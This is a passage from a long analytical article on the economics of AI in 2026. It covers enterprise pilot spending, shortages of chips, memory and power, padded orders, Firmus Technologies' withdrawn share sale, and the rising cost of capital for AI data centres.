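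AI could be quicker, because companies rent most of it and can start using a new model the day it comes out, without buying machines. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that extra equipment and other capital account for only about 15% of the productivity gains that executives expect from AI, compared with roughly half in the computer boom of the 1990s. But a company that spends a million dollars on tokens keeps only what its staff produced or learned, whereas a company that bought computers too early still had the computers. Tan's comparison to an arcade game fits in this respect, because the player takes home nothing except practice.

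The argument from history also has a weakness, which is that a technology that will never pay off looks the same at first as one at the start of a J-curve, and people remember electricity better than the failures. The argument would be more convincing if the heaviest users of AI were already outperforming others, but the British evidence on that is mixed. Heaton quotes the Bank of England as saying that productivity in information and communication, one of the industries most exposed to AI, has picked up but not risen above its average before the Covid pandemic. But Bank staff who visit companies increasingly hear that firms using AI "proficiently and at sufficient scale" can automate routine office work.

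The survey forecasts offer a fairly direct test of whether the delay is real. British firms expect AI to add about 0.9 percentage points a year, or roughly 2.7% over three years, more than five times what they report for the past three. American finance executives expected AI to raise revenue per worker by 1.8% in 2026, close to the improvement in output they said they had already seen in 2025. If that gain appears in their 2026 revenue, the delay was probably real, but Tan's version will look better if they report another 0.6% and forecast a big gain for 2027.

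### What happens to labs if pilots end

Tan thinks a sizable share of the labs' revenue from businesses comes from pilot projects, but neither he nor the labs have said how much. The Bank of England's figures are consistent with his worry, at least for Britain. Heaton reports that new AI activity accounted for just under a fifth of British economic growth since the start of 2026, but that this growth seemed to come from developing and installing AI rather than from gains among the companies that use it.

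Revenue from a pilot is less dependable than ordinary sales because a pilot has an end date, when someone has to decide whether to continue. A customer that is still experimenting can stop paying at the end of the month without losing anything it depends on, which is harder once it has rebuilt its call centre around a model.

Suppose a lab sells $10 billion a year to businesses, including $4 billion from pilots. If a quarter of the pilot spending leads to lasting use and those customers then spend four times as much, the lab still sells $10 billion a year after losing all the other pilots. If those customers only double their spending, sales fall to $8 billion. Labs can therefore survive a high failure rate as long as spending by the successful customers grows quickly. The timing may still hurt them, because a failed pilot immediately stops bringing in money, while a successful one can take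 a year or more to spread through a large company. Many of the cuts could also come together, because companies tend to set budgets once a year.

Charging by use speeds up the effect. Angelo reports that Anthropic has moved from a flat fee to charging for what customers use. Anthropic now earns more from enthusiastic customers, but it immediately loses revenue from those who lose interest, who might have kept paying a flat fee until they remembered to cancel.

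Falling token prices add to the risk. When the price halves, a lab has to sell twice as many tokens to keep the same revenue. In 2025 usage grew much faster than that, partly because some companies set out to use as many tokens as they could. If those companies now set limits, as Uber did, or switch to cheaper models, including Chinese ones, labs could lose revenue even from customers who are satisfied with AI. OpenAI's sales stalled in October and November, which could be a result of pilots ending, but the weak launch of GPT-6.2 would have had much the same effect.

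## The shortage of chips, memory and power

Tan doubts that most companies get their money's worth from AI, but he said on the panel that demand for computing power would exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030. Two days later ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on chips, warned that it would not be able to build enough machines in 2027 or 2028. This supports Tan's forecast, but most of the evidence for future demand is orders and plans, and buyers in a shortage have good reasons to ask for more than they need.

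### What the two executives forecast

According to 郑, Tan said that memory may no longer be scarce in about a year, that wafers may stay scarce until 2028 or 2029, and that power will get easier to obtain as new infrastructure comes into service. He forecast that computing as a whole would stay scarce for about a year longer than wafers. These forecasts are compatible, because a data centre needs all its parts at once and the slowest one delays the rest. A wafer that leaves the factory in 2029 must still be packaged, assembled and installed before anyone can use it.

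It is less clear whose supply he meant. In 龙's account, Tan said that demand is greater than "we" can supply, which could mean Broadcom or the whole industry, and Deutscher took it to mean the industry. The Reuters story on KSL describes the easing of the wafer and memory shortages as Broadcom's own experience. Broadcom told analysts in March that it had secured advanced wafers, memory and substrates (the boards that chips sit on) through 2028, according to the trade site BTW Media. A company with contracts that long could be getting over its shortages while smaller buyers still can't find parts.

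Journalists differ on what Lip-Bu Tan predicted for the next two to three years. IT之家's *英特尔CEO陈立武：未来两到三年AI硬件将持续短缺* (2026) reports that he expects AI hardware to remain in short supply for that long, while 郑 reports that he expects no marked slowdown in the industry over the same period. The first forecast is about supply and the second is about demand, and he may well have made both. Counted from the panel, the period ends between October 2028 and October 2029, close to Hock Tan's date for wafers.

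On memory, Hock Tan was talking about supply catching up, and Lip-Bu Tan, in 박's account, about slower growth.

The table lists their forecasts alongside the time it takes to add capacity. TSMC gave the figure for chip factories in April. The power figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks how long new American power plants wait to connect to the grid.

| Bottleneck | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | Forecast on the panel |
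|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | TSMC | two to three years for a factory | easing in 2028 or 2029 (Hock Tan) |
| Packaging | TSMC | often more than a year | none reported |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | two to three years for a factory | shortage may be over in about a year (Hock Tan); growth may slow first (Lip-Bu Tan) |
| Power | utilities, turbine makers | nearly five years for a typical plant | improving, no date (Hock Tan) |

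### Advanced wafers

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. BTW Media reports that it also made about 95% of the wafers produced by Broadcom's contract manufacturers in the first half of Broadcom's 2026 financial year. Broadcom warns investors that TSMC could give its capacity to other customers or raise prices.

TSMC first called capacity a challenge in January, according to the trade magazine Capacity. In March Natarajan Ramachandran, a marketing director at Broadcom, told reporters that TSMC was reaching its limits, though until a few years ago he would have called its capacity "infinite". He described a bottleneck that had "choked the supply chain in 2026" and said TSMC was adding capacity into 2027. By October Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, was talking about 2028 or 2029. The two men may not have been answering the same question, but the expected date of relief seems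 to have slipped during the year.

Tan's date is plausible given how long factories take to build. A factory that TSMC started on the day of the panel would open between October 2028 and October 2029. Whether that would end the shortage depends on how much demand grows in the meantime. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company was trying not to become a bottleneck and that meeting demand would take time.

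A new factory also needs machines from ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which use very short-wavelength light to print a chip's smallest features. ASML's sales for the quarter to 27 September were €11.662 billion, up 55.2% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales*. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that net income rose from €2.92 billion to €4.96 billion in one quarter. The company also raised the lower end of its sales forecast for the year, which is now €44 billion to €45 billion, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026).

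ASML had already planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Together, the increases would let it build 69% more machines than in 2026. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even this would not fully meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*). In September, ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

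Building 69% more machines a year adds much less than 69% to the growth of chip production, because chip makers keep using the machines they already have. Say they own 1,000 at the end of 2026 and ASML can ship 200 a year. At that rate their capacity would grow by 20% in 2027. With both increases ASML ships 260 machines in 2027 and 338 in 2028, and capacity grows by 26% and then 27%. By the end of 2028 chip makers have about 1,600 machines, 60% more than they started with. (The numbers are invented, and real machines also get faster.)

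Broadcom expects its AI revenue to quadruple between its 2026 and 2028 financial years. If the supply of advanced wafers grows at roughly the pace in the example, AI chip revenue can grow that fast only if AI chips take wafers from other products, such as phones and PCs, or earn more per wafer. So the shortage could continue for everyone else even after Broadcom's customers have what they want.

Fouquet's warning makes the later end of Tan's range look more likely than the earlier one. A chip maker that can't get enough machines in 2028 will probably still be short of wafers for part of 2029, because installing a machine takes months and turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes several more.

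However, ASML's outlook is not independent evidence of how many people will want AI. Fouquet said that customers were raising their forecasts mainly because of how large and long-lasting they expected AI investment to be. TSMC bases its plans on what Nvidia and Broadcom tell it, and they rely on the labs and hyperscalers, so if the labs are wrong about demand in 2028, the companies further up the supply chain will be wrong too.

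Upgrades to machines that customers already own are more modest but better evidence in ASML's results. According to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026), Fouquet singled them out as surprisingly strong. An upgrade can raise a factory's output without the wait for a new machine, and the chip maker pays for it now. Customers who buy upgrades are probably short of capacity today, whatever happens in 2028.

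### Packaging and small parts

CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method, joins a processor to its memory on a base that must be larger than all the chips on it combined. As AI chips grow, fewer bases fit on each round wafer and more of the wafer's edge goes to waste, so TSMC needs more packaging capacity even to make the same number of chips.

TSMC is developing a successor to CoWoS called CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels and should waste less. In April it told analysts that CoWoS was still its main approach. BTW Media had earlier quoted Hock Tan as saying that CoWoS was full until late 2026 and was delaying Broadcom's deliveries. The site later withdrew the claim because the warning about TSMC came from Ramachandran, who had not said this about CoWoS.

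Shortages of much cheaper parts can also delay a data centre. Ramachandran said that lasers were scarce, and that the wait for the circuit boards in optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, had grown from about six weeks to six months. Thousands of finished accelerators are of little use for training a large model without the links between them. Lumentum, which makes lasers for such links, had reported before the panel that products were sold out five years ahead, according to The Next Web's *AI bosses say demand is ‘almost unlimited’*. Tan's forecasts, as reported, didn't mention these parts, but if Lumentum is right, at least one of them could stay scarce for longer than anything he did mention.

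### High-bandwidth memory

A processor can do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory can feed it data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking memory chips and running thousands of connections through the stack. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large amounts.

HBM also makes other memory scarce. Micron said in 2024 that HBM used about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of standard memory. A factory that switches a tenth of its wafers to HBM therefore loses 10% of its standard memory output and gains only about a third as much HBM. Buyers of phones and PCs compete with AI for what remains. IT之家 notes that memory prices had been rising for months when the panel met.

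Tan's forecast that the shortage could end in about a year is bolder than his others. New memory factories take two to three years to build, so any that help by October 2027 must already be well under way. Some are, including one in Idaho from which Micron said in December 2025 that it expected the first wafers in mid-2027. But new factories usually start with small volumes, and customers test HBM for months before they accept it. The shortage could ease in late 2027 if several projects arrive on time, but it is unlikely to have ended completely by then.

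The history of memory makers supports his view more strongly. Their products are fairly standard, so buyers can switch suppliers, and the makers tend to expand at the same time when prices are high. After the shortages of the Covid pandemic, customers used up their stocks instead of ordering more, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year. Investors seem to remember this. The Next Web reports that when Samsung forecast a huge rise in profit earlier in 2026, its shares still fell.

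Tan buys memory, which gives him good information about the market and also an interest in lower prices. A supplier who hears a large customer predict the end of a shortage may be more willing to sign a long contract at or below today's price. There is no sign that Tan made the prediction for that reason.

### Electricity

The last bottleneck is power, which has little to do with chip makers. Before a large data centre can open, a utility has to study whether its lines can carry the load, then often build a substation and order transformers. Someone also has to generate the electricity. The plans of Tan's largest customers alone would require about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

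Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 took almost five years to go from applying for a grid connection to starting commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008. At that pace, a plant that applied on the day of the panel would start up in late 2031. Any relief before 2030 must therefore come mostly from plants already in the queue, or from generators that data-centre owners install on their own sites. Many of those generators burn gas, and gas turbines also have a backlog. GE Vernova, a leading maker, had about 80 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved at the end of 2025.

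Hock Tan's forecast that power will improve is the hardest to check because he gave no date, and the building times offer it little support. According to The Next Web, Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel before Lip-Bu Tan, named energy as the only real limit on AI, in effect disagreeing with the forecast. On 7 October 李 published an article with a headline warning that American data centres might install racks of equipment and have no power to switch them on.

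Delays in getting power are expensive. A chip with a useful life of five years loses a tenth of it if it sits for six months in a building without electricity, and it may be outdated by the time it starts running.

### Intel's unfilled orders

Intel disclosed in September that it could meet only half its orders for CPUs, which have become scarce because AI systems now use more of them per GPU. When Lip-Bu Tan presented Intel's second-quarter results, he said that systems for training AI used to have eight GPUs for every CPU and now have four, according to IT之家. If the number of GPUs grows by 50% while that ratio halves, the number of CPUs has to triple. Intel's revenue from data centres and AI rose 59% in the second quarter, which shows that much of the demand was real.

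But the disclosure doesn't mean that Intel would sell twice as much if it had the factories. 龙 links to a headline that Intel was meeting half of "demand", while Deutscher says half of "orders". The two are about the same in a normal market but can differ widely during a shortage.

Suppose ten buyers each need 100 chips, but their supplier can make only 800. The supplier shares them out in proportion to orders, so each buyer gets 80. Next time, the buyers expect to get 80% of what they order, so they order 125 each. The supplier now has orders for 1,250 chips and can fill 64% of them, which still gives each buyer 80. The buyers raise their orders again, to 156 each, and the supplier can fill about 51%. The buyers still need only a quarter more chips than the supplier can make, but judging by its orders, demand is almost double its capacity.

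The damage comes once the supplier can make 1,000 chips. Everyone then gets what they need and stops padding their orders, so orders drop from about 1,560 to 1,000, or by 36%, even though customers are using more chips than ever. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a 1997 paper by Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, calls padding orders in this way shortage gaming. Cisco's customers did it during the internet boom, ordering more network equipment than they needed because deliveries were slow. In 2001 the company wrote off more than $2 billion of stock.

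AMD sells CPUs that do much the same job as Intel's, so a buyer can easily order from both companies and cancel whichever order is slower to arrive. Nothing published shows that Intel's customers are doing this.

### Evidence of padded orders

Duplicate orders are less likely for custom chips, because OpenAI can buy Jalapeno only from Broadcom, and an order for a chip that suits only one company is hard to cancel cheaply. But OpenAI can plan to use both Jalapeno and Nvidia's GPUs without knowing how many of each it will need. If Broadcom and Nvidia both reserve wafers at TSMC for the same expected growth, TSMC counts that growth twice, even though nobody has placed a false order. BTW Media points out that TSMC has to divide its capacity among customers without building too much, in case orders change.

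A more common habit is reserving early. Fouquet said that some of ASML's customers were interested in ordering machines for 2029 and even 2030. They may need those machines, but a customer who switches from ordering one year ahead to ordering three years ahead places three years of orders in one year. The supplier's order book triples even though the customer wants the same number of machines each year. Customers can also express interest without paying anything, so their interest becomes good evidence of demand only when they pay large, non-refundable deposits.

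Electricity requests are the clearest proof that AI companies ask for more than they need. In 2025 AEP Ohio, an American utility, began requiring large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they had requested, whether they used it or not. Requests fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Developers had been applying in several places for a single data centre, or applying before they had customers. Power plant developers also request more grid connections than they use. Only about a fifth of the American projects that applied for a connection between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023.

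Companies are less likely to exaggerate their need for chips that much, because wafers are expensive, while a place in a utility's queue used to cost very little. Long contracts such as Broadcom's make it even less likely. But companies that exaggerated their need for power probably exaggerated some of their other needs too.

Meta's plan to sell excess computing power, which The Next Web mentions, is harder to interpret. Meta has presumably bought more than it can use at the moment. But it can only sell the surplus profitably if others are short of computing power, and selling it to them is a sensible way to relieve a shortage. If several hyperscalers start doing this and rental prices fall, that will be a strong sign that orders have exceeded use.

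Waiting times are probably a better guide to the shortage than order books. BTW Media suggests treating missed deliveries and longer waits as signs that the shortage is getting worse, and shorter waits and rising shipments as signs that it is easing. Buyers who have padded their orders tend to cancel when waits get shorter, so demand could weaken soon after supply starts to improve.

### What would end the shortage early

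Tan's two conditions for a slowdown, slower adoption of advanced models and an end to their improvement, would affect different kinds of computing. Slower adoption would mainly reduce inference. If Tan is right that companies are wasting money, slower adoption is the more likely of the two, because finance directors who agree with him will cut their token budgets.

If models stopped improving, labs would have less reason to train bigger ones. Inference could still grow for years as companies learned to use existing models. Competition would probably make inference cheaper, since rivals would catch up with a leader whose models were no longer improving. Labs could also decide to slow down, as investors feared in September after Dario Amodei's essay. Tan's two conditions don't quite cover that possibility.

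Suppliers can lose sales even if demand for chips doesn't fall. In the earlier example, chip makers own about 1,600 of ASML's machines at the end of 2028, including 338 bought that year. If they want 13% more capacity in 2029, about half the growth of the year before, they need only 208 new machines. Chip production still rises, but ASML's shipments fall by 38%. Economists call this the accelerator principle (unrelated to accelerator chips), and it explains why companies that sell equipment have deeper slumps than their customers.

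The same arithmetic applies to Broadcom, because most of its AI chips go into new data centres. If its customers added as many gigawatts in 2029 as in 2028, at the same price, Broadcom's AI revenue would stay flat even though the world's computing power kept growing.

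## Firmus's withdrawn share sale and the cost of capital

Tan expected the shortages of memory, wafers and power to ease as suppliers expanded, but he was less hopeful about money. Deutscher quotes him as saying that access to capital "might be the biggest constraint" on AI. According to 龙, Tan argued that the industry had dealt with one supply bottleneck after another over the past two years, but that capital was a different kind of problem.

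In KSL's copy of the Reuters story, Tan calls capital the biggest constraint facing Broadcom, but in most other accounts he is talking about the whole industry. Broadcom itself had $13.7 billion of cash left over in a single quarter, so if Tan did mean Broadcom, he was presumably thinking of customers who can't raise the money for its chips. In that case, the two versions mean nearly the same thing.

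Lip-Bu Tan agreed with him. "If there's any challenge in the front, it's capital and the cost of capital," he said, adding that in the longer run people want to see a return. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders demand for their money. 郑 reports that Lip-Bu Tan thought it was rising for AI companies. A company can run short of capital because nobody will fund it, or because those who would fund it want a higher return than its project can earn.

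### A data-centre company that pays before it earns

On Friday 9 October, three days before the panel, the Australian company Firmus Technologies withdrew what would have been the second-largest share sale in the country's history. No report shows that Hock Tan mentioned it, but Osmonbekov and 李 both used it to illustrate his warning.

Firmus began as a bitcoin miner in 2019 and is now a neocloud, a company that buys AI chips, installs them in data centres and rents out the computing power. Its customers, which include Meta and OpenAI, sign multi-year contracts and must pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. Sean (2026), in *What Does Firmus Do?*, counts 46 megawatts running in Melbourne and Singapore and about 865 more under construction or planned in Tasmania, Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Batam.

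Firmus's plans are far larger than its present business. In the year to June 2026, it lost $68.2 million on revenue of $50.8 million. It has committed to buying $8.3 billion of chips for Batam, more than 160 times that revenue, and up to $550 million of advance payments are due by December.

Sean explains that Nvidia, the landlords and the builders get paid before Firmus earns its margin. Suppose a neocloud signs a customer who will pay $3 billion a year for five years. The chips cost $8 billion and running the site costs $1 billion a year. The company takes in $15 billion and spends $13 billion, so the contract is profitable before interest. But it has to find the $8 billion before the customer pays anything, and it needs four years to earn that back. Each new contract like this increases the company's need for outside money, even when the customer is as reliable as Meta.

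### How the sale failed

Firmus offered its shares at A$11 each to raise $5 billion. At that price the company was worth $30.6 billion, nearly three times its value in August, according to Murdoch and Chen (2026), in *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO*. The August valuation came from a private sale of $2 billion of shares to Nvidia, Blackstone, Coatue and Jane Street, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn*. In April, Firmus had wanted to raise only $2 billion from the listing, as Dina (2026) notes in *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value*.

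钛媒体's *据称Firmus在搁置IPO计划后寻求融资至多30亿美元*, a Chinese news brief, reports that existing investors had planned to take about half of the shares. The banks and brokers selling the rest said interest was "well in excess of the offer size". Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) describes how the sale failed within a week. On Tuesday the founder of CDC, which owns the Melbourne data centre that Firmus uses, revealed that the two companies had abandoned a plan to build more sites together. By Wednesday night the bankers were considering A$9 a share. On Thursday Australian newspapers reported a price of about A$8.25, according to AAP's *Hero to zero* (2026). Firmus withdrew the sale on Friday morning.

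Firmus blamed "recent market volatility and prevailing market conditions", but that can't be the whole explanation. The bankers had already spent a day considering a lower price when the news about OpenAI's $50 billion came out on Thursday and sent AI shares down. The news may have ended the attempt, but buyers were already scarce.

The price is a better explanation. At $30.6 billion, Firmus was seeking a valuation of about 600 times its last year's revenue, while OpenAI was seeking about 25 times its annualised revenue. The comparison is unfair to Firmus in one respect, because its large Melbourne site had barely begun to count: Firmus had booked only $1,327 of revenue in Australia by June. Buyers would have been paying for future contracts, which were worth $19.4 billion according to the directors' letter in the accounts but reportedly $72.8 billion according to the offer document. The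 two figures may cover different things, but an investor who noticed the gap would still want an explanation before paying A$11 a share.

Cheng (2026), in *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk*, took the withdrawal as a sign that investors were looking harder at AI infrastructure companies' valuations, their funding needs and their ability to build what they promise. Local opposition to the Tasmanian sites added to doubts about whether Firmus could build there.

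Even at A$8.25, Firmus would have been worth about $23 billion, more than twice its August value. To raise the same sum at that price, Firmus would have needed to sell a third more shares, and the new shareholders would have owned about 21% of the company instead of 16%. The board said the available terms didn't reflect the strength of the business. So the owners may have turned down money, although no report shows that the bankers had found enough buyers at the lower price.

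Firmus's withdrawn share sale is therefore weak evidence that capital had run out. It is better evidence that investors had started to check what they were buying, which weighs against Tan's complaint that many of them have no clue.

### What Firmus did next

Firmus then turned to private investors. On the day of the withdrawal, 钛媒体 reported that the company was in talks to raise $2 billion to $3 billion from its existing shareholders, possibly as a mix of shares and debt. Later in October, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk* reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. On 23 November, Firmus was considering a $1.5 billion bond, according to 东方财富网's *由英伟达支持的AI公司Firmus正考虑发行15亿美元债券* (2026). That is almost three times December's advance payments, but less than a fifth of the cost of the chips for Batam.

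Much of whatever Nvidia invests will presumably come back to it as payment for chips. This is a form of vendor financing, in which a seller helps its customers raise the money to buy its goods. Nvidia has a reason to invest that an ordinary shareholder lacks, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence that Firmus is a good investment.

Delaying the listing could also dilute some owners' stakes, because other investors were due to receive bonus shares if Firmus had not listed by 30 November. Chan reports that in November the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to several countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Firmus operates in one and plans to build in the other, which adds a risk for lenders.

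The missing $5 billion matters more than its size suggests, because Firmus also planned to borrow about $30 billion, according to AAP. Shareholders take losses before lenders do, so lenders usually want to see a certain amount of shareholders' money in a project before they put in their own. If they insist on one dollar of shares for every six dollars of debt, each dollar that Firmus fails to raise from shareholders holds up seven dollars of building. (Information Age puts the whole plan at 51 billion, once in US and once in Australian dollars. The Australian figure looks right, since it equals about $36 billion, close to the shares and the debt added together.)

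### When hyperscalers' own cash runs short

Hyperscalers have profits from their other businesses, so they can spend much more than Firmus before they need outside capital. The table shows the 2025 free cash flow of three hyperscalers, taken from their annual results, and how much they said early in 2026 they would spend that year. Free cash flow is the cash left from running their businesses after capital expenditure.

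| Company | Cash from operations, 2025 | Free cash flow, 2025 | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $140 billion | $11 billion | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $165 billion | $73 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $116 billion | $44 billion | $115–135 billion |

At the midpoint of each range, the three companies planned to spend about $505 billion. Their operations had generated $421 billion in cash the year before, so that cash flow had to grow by 20% just to cover the plans, before any dividends or share buybacks. That was achievable, since Amazon's operating cash flow had grown by about that much in 2025.

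The three companies will have to borrow if their spending keeps growing faster than the cash they bring in. Suppose they bring in $505 billion in 2026 and spend all of it. If their cash grows by another 20% in 2027 and their spending by 40%, they will be about $100 billion short. They could easily borrow that much once. Borrowing more every year would be harder, because the interest would reduce the cash left for new data centres.

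Osmonbekov notes that some analysts expect AI capital spending to grow more slowly next year. If that happens because the hyperscalers don't want to spend more than they earn, capital will have limited the industry as Tan predicted, even though no lender has refused anyone a loan.

### What higher interest rates do to a data centre

Companies borrowing in October 2026 had to compete with the American government, which was paying an unusually high rate. On 8 October the yield on its ten-year bonds, the yearly return to someone who buys one and holds it, fell to 5.219%. The thirty-year yield was 5.601%. Both figures come from 信報財經新聞's *國際早班車丨OpenAI披露年化收入僅500億美元 低於早前預期*, a Hong Kong morning news round-up. The ten-year yield was about one percentage point lower at the start of the year.

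Investors regard the government as the safest borrower, so everyone else pays a higher interest rate. With the ten-year yield at 5.2%, a strong company paying one percentage point more would borrow at 6.2%, and a weak one paying four points more at 9.2%. In the same round-up, Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, warned that investors might become less willing to fund the American budget deficit. If they did, the government would have to offer higher yields, and AI companies would pay more to borrow even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed.

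How much this hurts depends on the length of the loan. The table shows the yearly cost of borrowing $10 billion and repaying it in equal instalments. Lenders want their money back while the asset still has value, so loans for chips are short, but loans for buildings and power equipment can be much longer.

| Loan of $10 billion | Yearly cost at 6% | Yearly cost at 9% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
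| Over 5 years, as for chips | $2.37 billion | $2.57 billion | 8% |
| Over 20 years, as for buildings and power | $0.87 billion | $1.10 billion | 26% |

The five-year borrower must repay an average of $2 billion of principal a year, whatever the interest rate, so interest is a small part of each payment. The twenty-year borrower repays an average of $0.5 billion of principal a year, so interest is a much larger share of the payments.

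Chips still account for most of the extra cost in dollars, because they cost so much more than the building. Margulies (2026), in *Asia’s AI hardware bet has a financing problem*, describes chips as the dominant cost of AI infrastructure and describes a new market of lenders that deal only in chips. If an owner borrows $50 billion for a large data centre, including $35 billion for chips, the yearly payments come to $9.6 billion at 6% and $10.6 billion at 9%. Chips account for two thirds of that 11% increase. An increase of this size would stop projects that were barely worth doing, but few others.

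A change in how much lenders are willing to lend can do far more damage. Suppose a neocloud has $2 billion of its own and lenders will cover 80% of the price of its chips, so it can buy $10 billion worth. If the lenders become nervous and will cover only 60%, it can buy only $5 billion worth, even if the interest rate hasn't changed.

Lenders often prefer to lend less rather than charge more. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained why in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981). If a lender can't tell safe borrowers from reckless ones and charges everyone a higher rate, the safe borrowers leave, because they expect to repay in full and the loan is no longer worth it. The reckless ones stay, since they will default if things go badly. Above a certain rate, the lender loses more from defaults than it gains in interest, so it turns people away instead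 of raising the rate further.

This connects two of Tan's warnings. If investors and lenders don't understand AI companies, they can't tell the good ones from the bad, and even sound companies may fail to raise money.

### Companies that raised money easily

Intel's share sale fits poorly with its chief executive Lip-Bu Tan's remark that capital is a challenge. In August, two months before he said this, the company sold 210.5 million new shares at $95 each, as 龙 reports. It had planned to raise $15 billion and raised about $20 billion. Companies don't usually enlarge a sale by a third unless buyers want more shares than were first offered.

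NextDC, another Australian data-centre company, announced in September that it was raising A$1.1 billion. *NextDC raises A$1.1bn in convertible notes* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the company's third capital raising since April, and that it expected capital expenditure of up to A$5.75 billion in its 2027 financial year. Australian investors were therefore still funding data centres a month before they turned down Firmus. NextDC mainly rents out space and power to customers who bring their own machines, so its investors bear less of the risk that chips will lose their value.

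Technology companies across Asia and the Pacific raised $125.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Big ticket tech deals needed to keep pace with AI growth boom* (2026). Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, expected most of the big technology companies to raise more money. Blackstone earns money from such deals and owns part of Firmus. 李 links to a 6 October headline about banks moving into GPU loans in Asia, so the number of possible lenders was growing just before the panel.

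The best evidence against a general shortage of capital came five weeks later, on 19 November, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq and raised about $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock-market listing. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. That made the shares Anthropic sold worth almost $14 billion more than it received for them, so it could probably have charged more.

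Anthropic did this in a worse market than the one Firmus complained about. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on that exchange, had fallen about 13% from its peak in early October. Chan adds that Nvidia's shares kept falling although its revenue had more than doubled, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. If volatility alone had made Firmus withdraw its sale, Anthropic's sale should have struggled too.

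### Who is short of capital

These cases suggest that capital in late 2026 was scarce for some companies and plentiful for others, and that investors seem to have distinguished between them reasonably well. Anthropic had an operating profit and billions of dollars in sales, and after its first day of trading investors valued it at about 26 times its third-quarter sales pace, compared with the 600 times that Firmus wanted. Intel's customers want more CPUs than it can supply. Firmus had little revenue, needed to take on large debts and couldn't postpone a purchase.

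This kind of capital shortage differs from a wafer shortage, in which even a company with a brilliant plan has to wait for chips until TSMC has spare capacity. Investors who refuse to fund a company usually doubt its plan, and most would change their minds if they saw profits, as Lip-Bu Tan's remark about returns implies. Calling capital the biggest constraint on AI therefore partly means that AI doesn't yet earn enough.

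Tan could still be right about the next two years, because the amounts are so large. Broadcom's plans with OpenAI and Anthropic cover more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. OpenAI's Stargate project put the cost of 10 gigawatts at $500 billion, and at that rate 20 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion. The two labs had about $260 billion in cash before Anthropic's listing, which brings the total to roughly $340 billion. Even if they spent all of it on data centres and none on covering their losses, someone else would have to provide the remaining $660 billion. Custom chips should lower the cost, but hardly enough to avoid borrowing.

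The largest stock-market listing in history would pay for about 1.6 gigawatts at the Stargate price. Anthropic can't list twice, so it will have to raise most of its money in other ways. Chip makers appear to expect this, since Nvidia is helping to raise outside money for AI infrastructure and Broadcom is backing loans for its customers' chips. Neither company would have much reason to do this if its customers could easily raise all the money themselves.

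Temasek's chief executive had wanted AI investment to be more spread out, CNA reported, but in the following weeks it appeared to become more concentrated. That suits Broadcom as long as its few large customers get the money. The concentration would be much more dangerous for Broadcom if investors lost confidence in one of them, since nobody else is likely to want chips designed for that customer.

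### Official warnings on AI debt

Official bodies worried about AI debt well before Tan spoke, but mostly feared that lenders were being too generous. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. Companies would have to raise about half of that from outside, mostly by borrowing. The Bank warned that a fall in AI share prices could then cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders.

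The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published the bulletin *Financing the AI boom* in January 2026. In it, Iñaki Aldasoro and two colleagues found that investment funds that make loans directly to companies had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related businesses, up from almost nothing. These borrowers paid about the same interest rates as companies in other industries, yet share prices made sense only if AI companies grew extraordinarily fast. The bulletin concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

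That finding is evidence against Tan's claim for the start of 2026, because lenders who charge AI companies no more than other borrowers are not treating capital as scarce. But by October, the government's borrowing costs had risen by a percentage point, and at least one group of investors had refused to pay the price an AI company asked.

In January, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that world economic growth would be about 0.4 percentage points lower if AI share prices fell moderately and borrowing became harder. Such a fall in share prices could also cause the shortage that Tan described. A company whose share price has dropped by a third has to sell 50% more shares to raise the same amount, and at the same time its lenders are likely to want more of the cost paid up front.

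## Broadcom's part in financing chips for OpenAI and Anthropic

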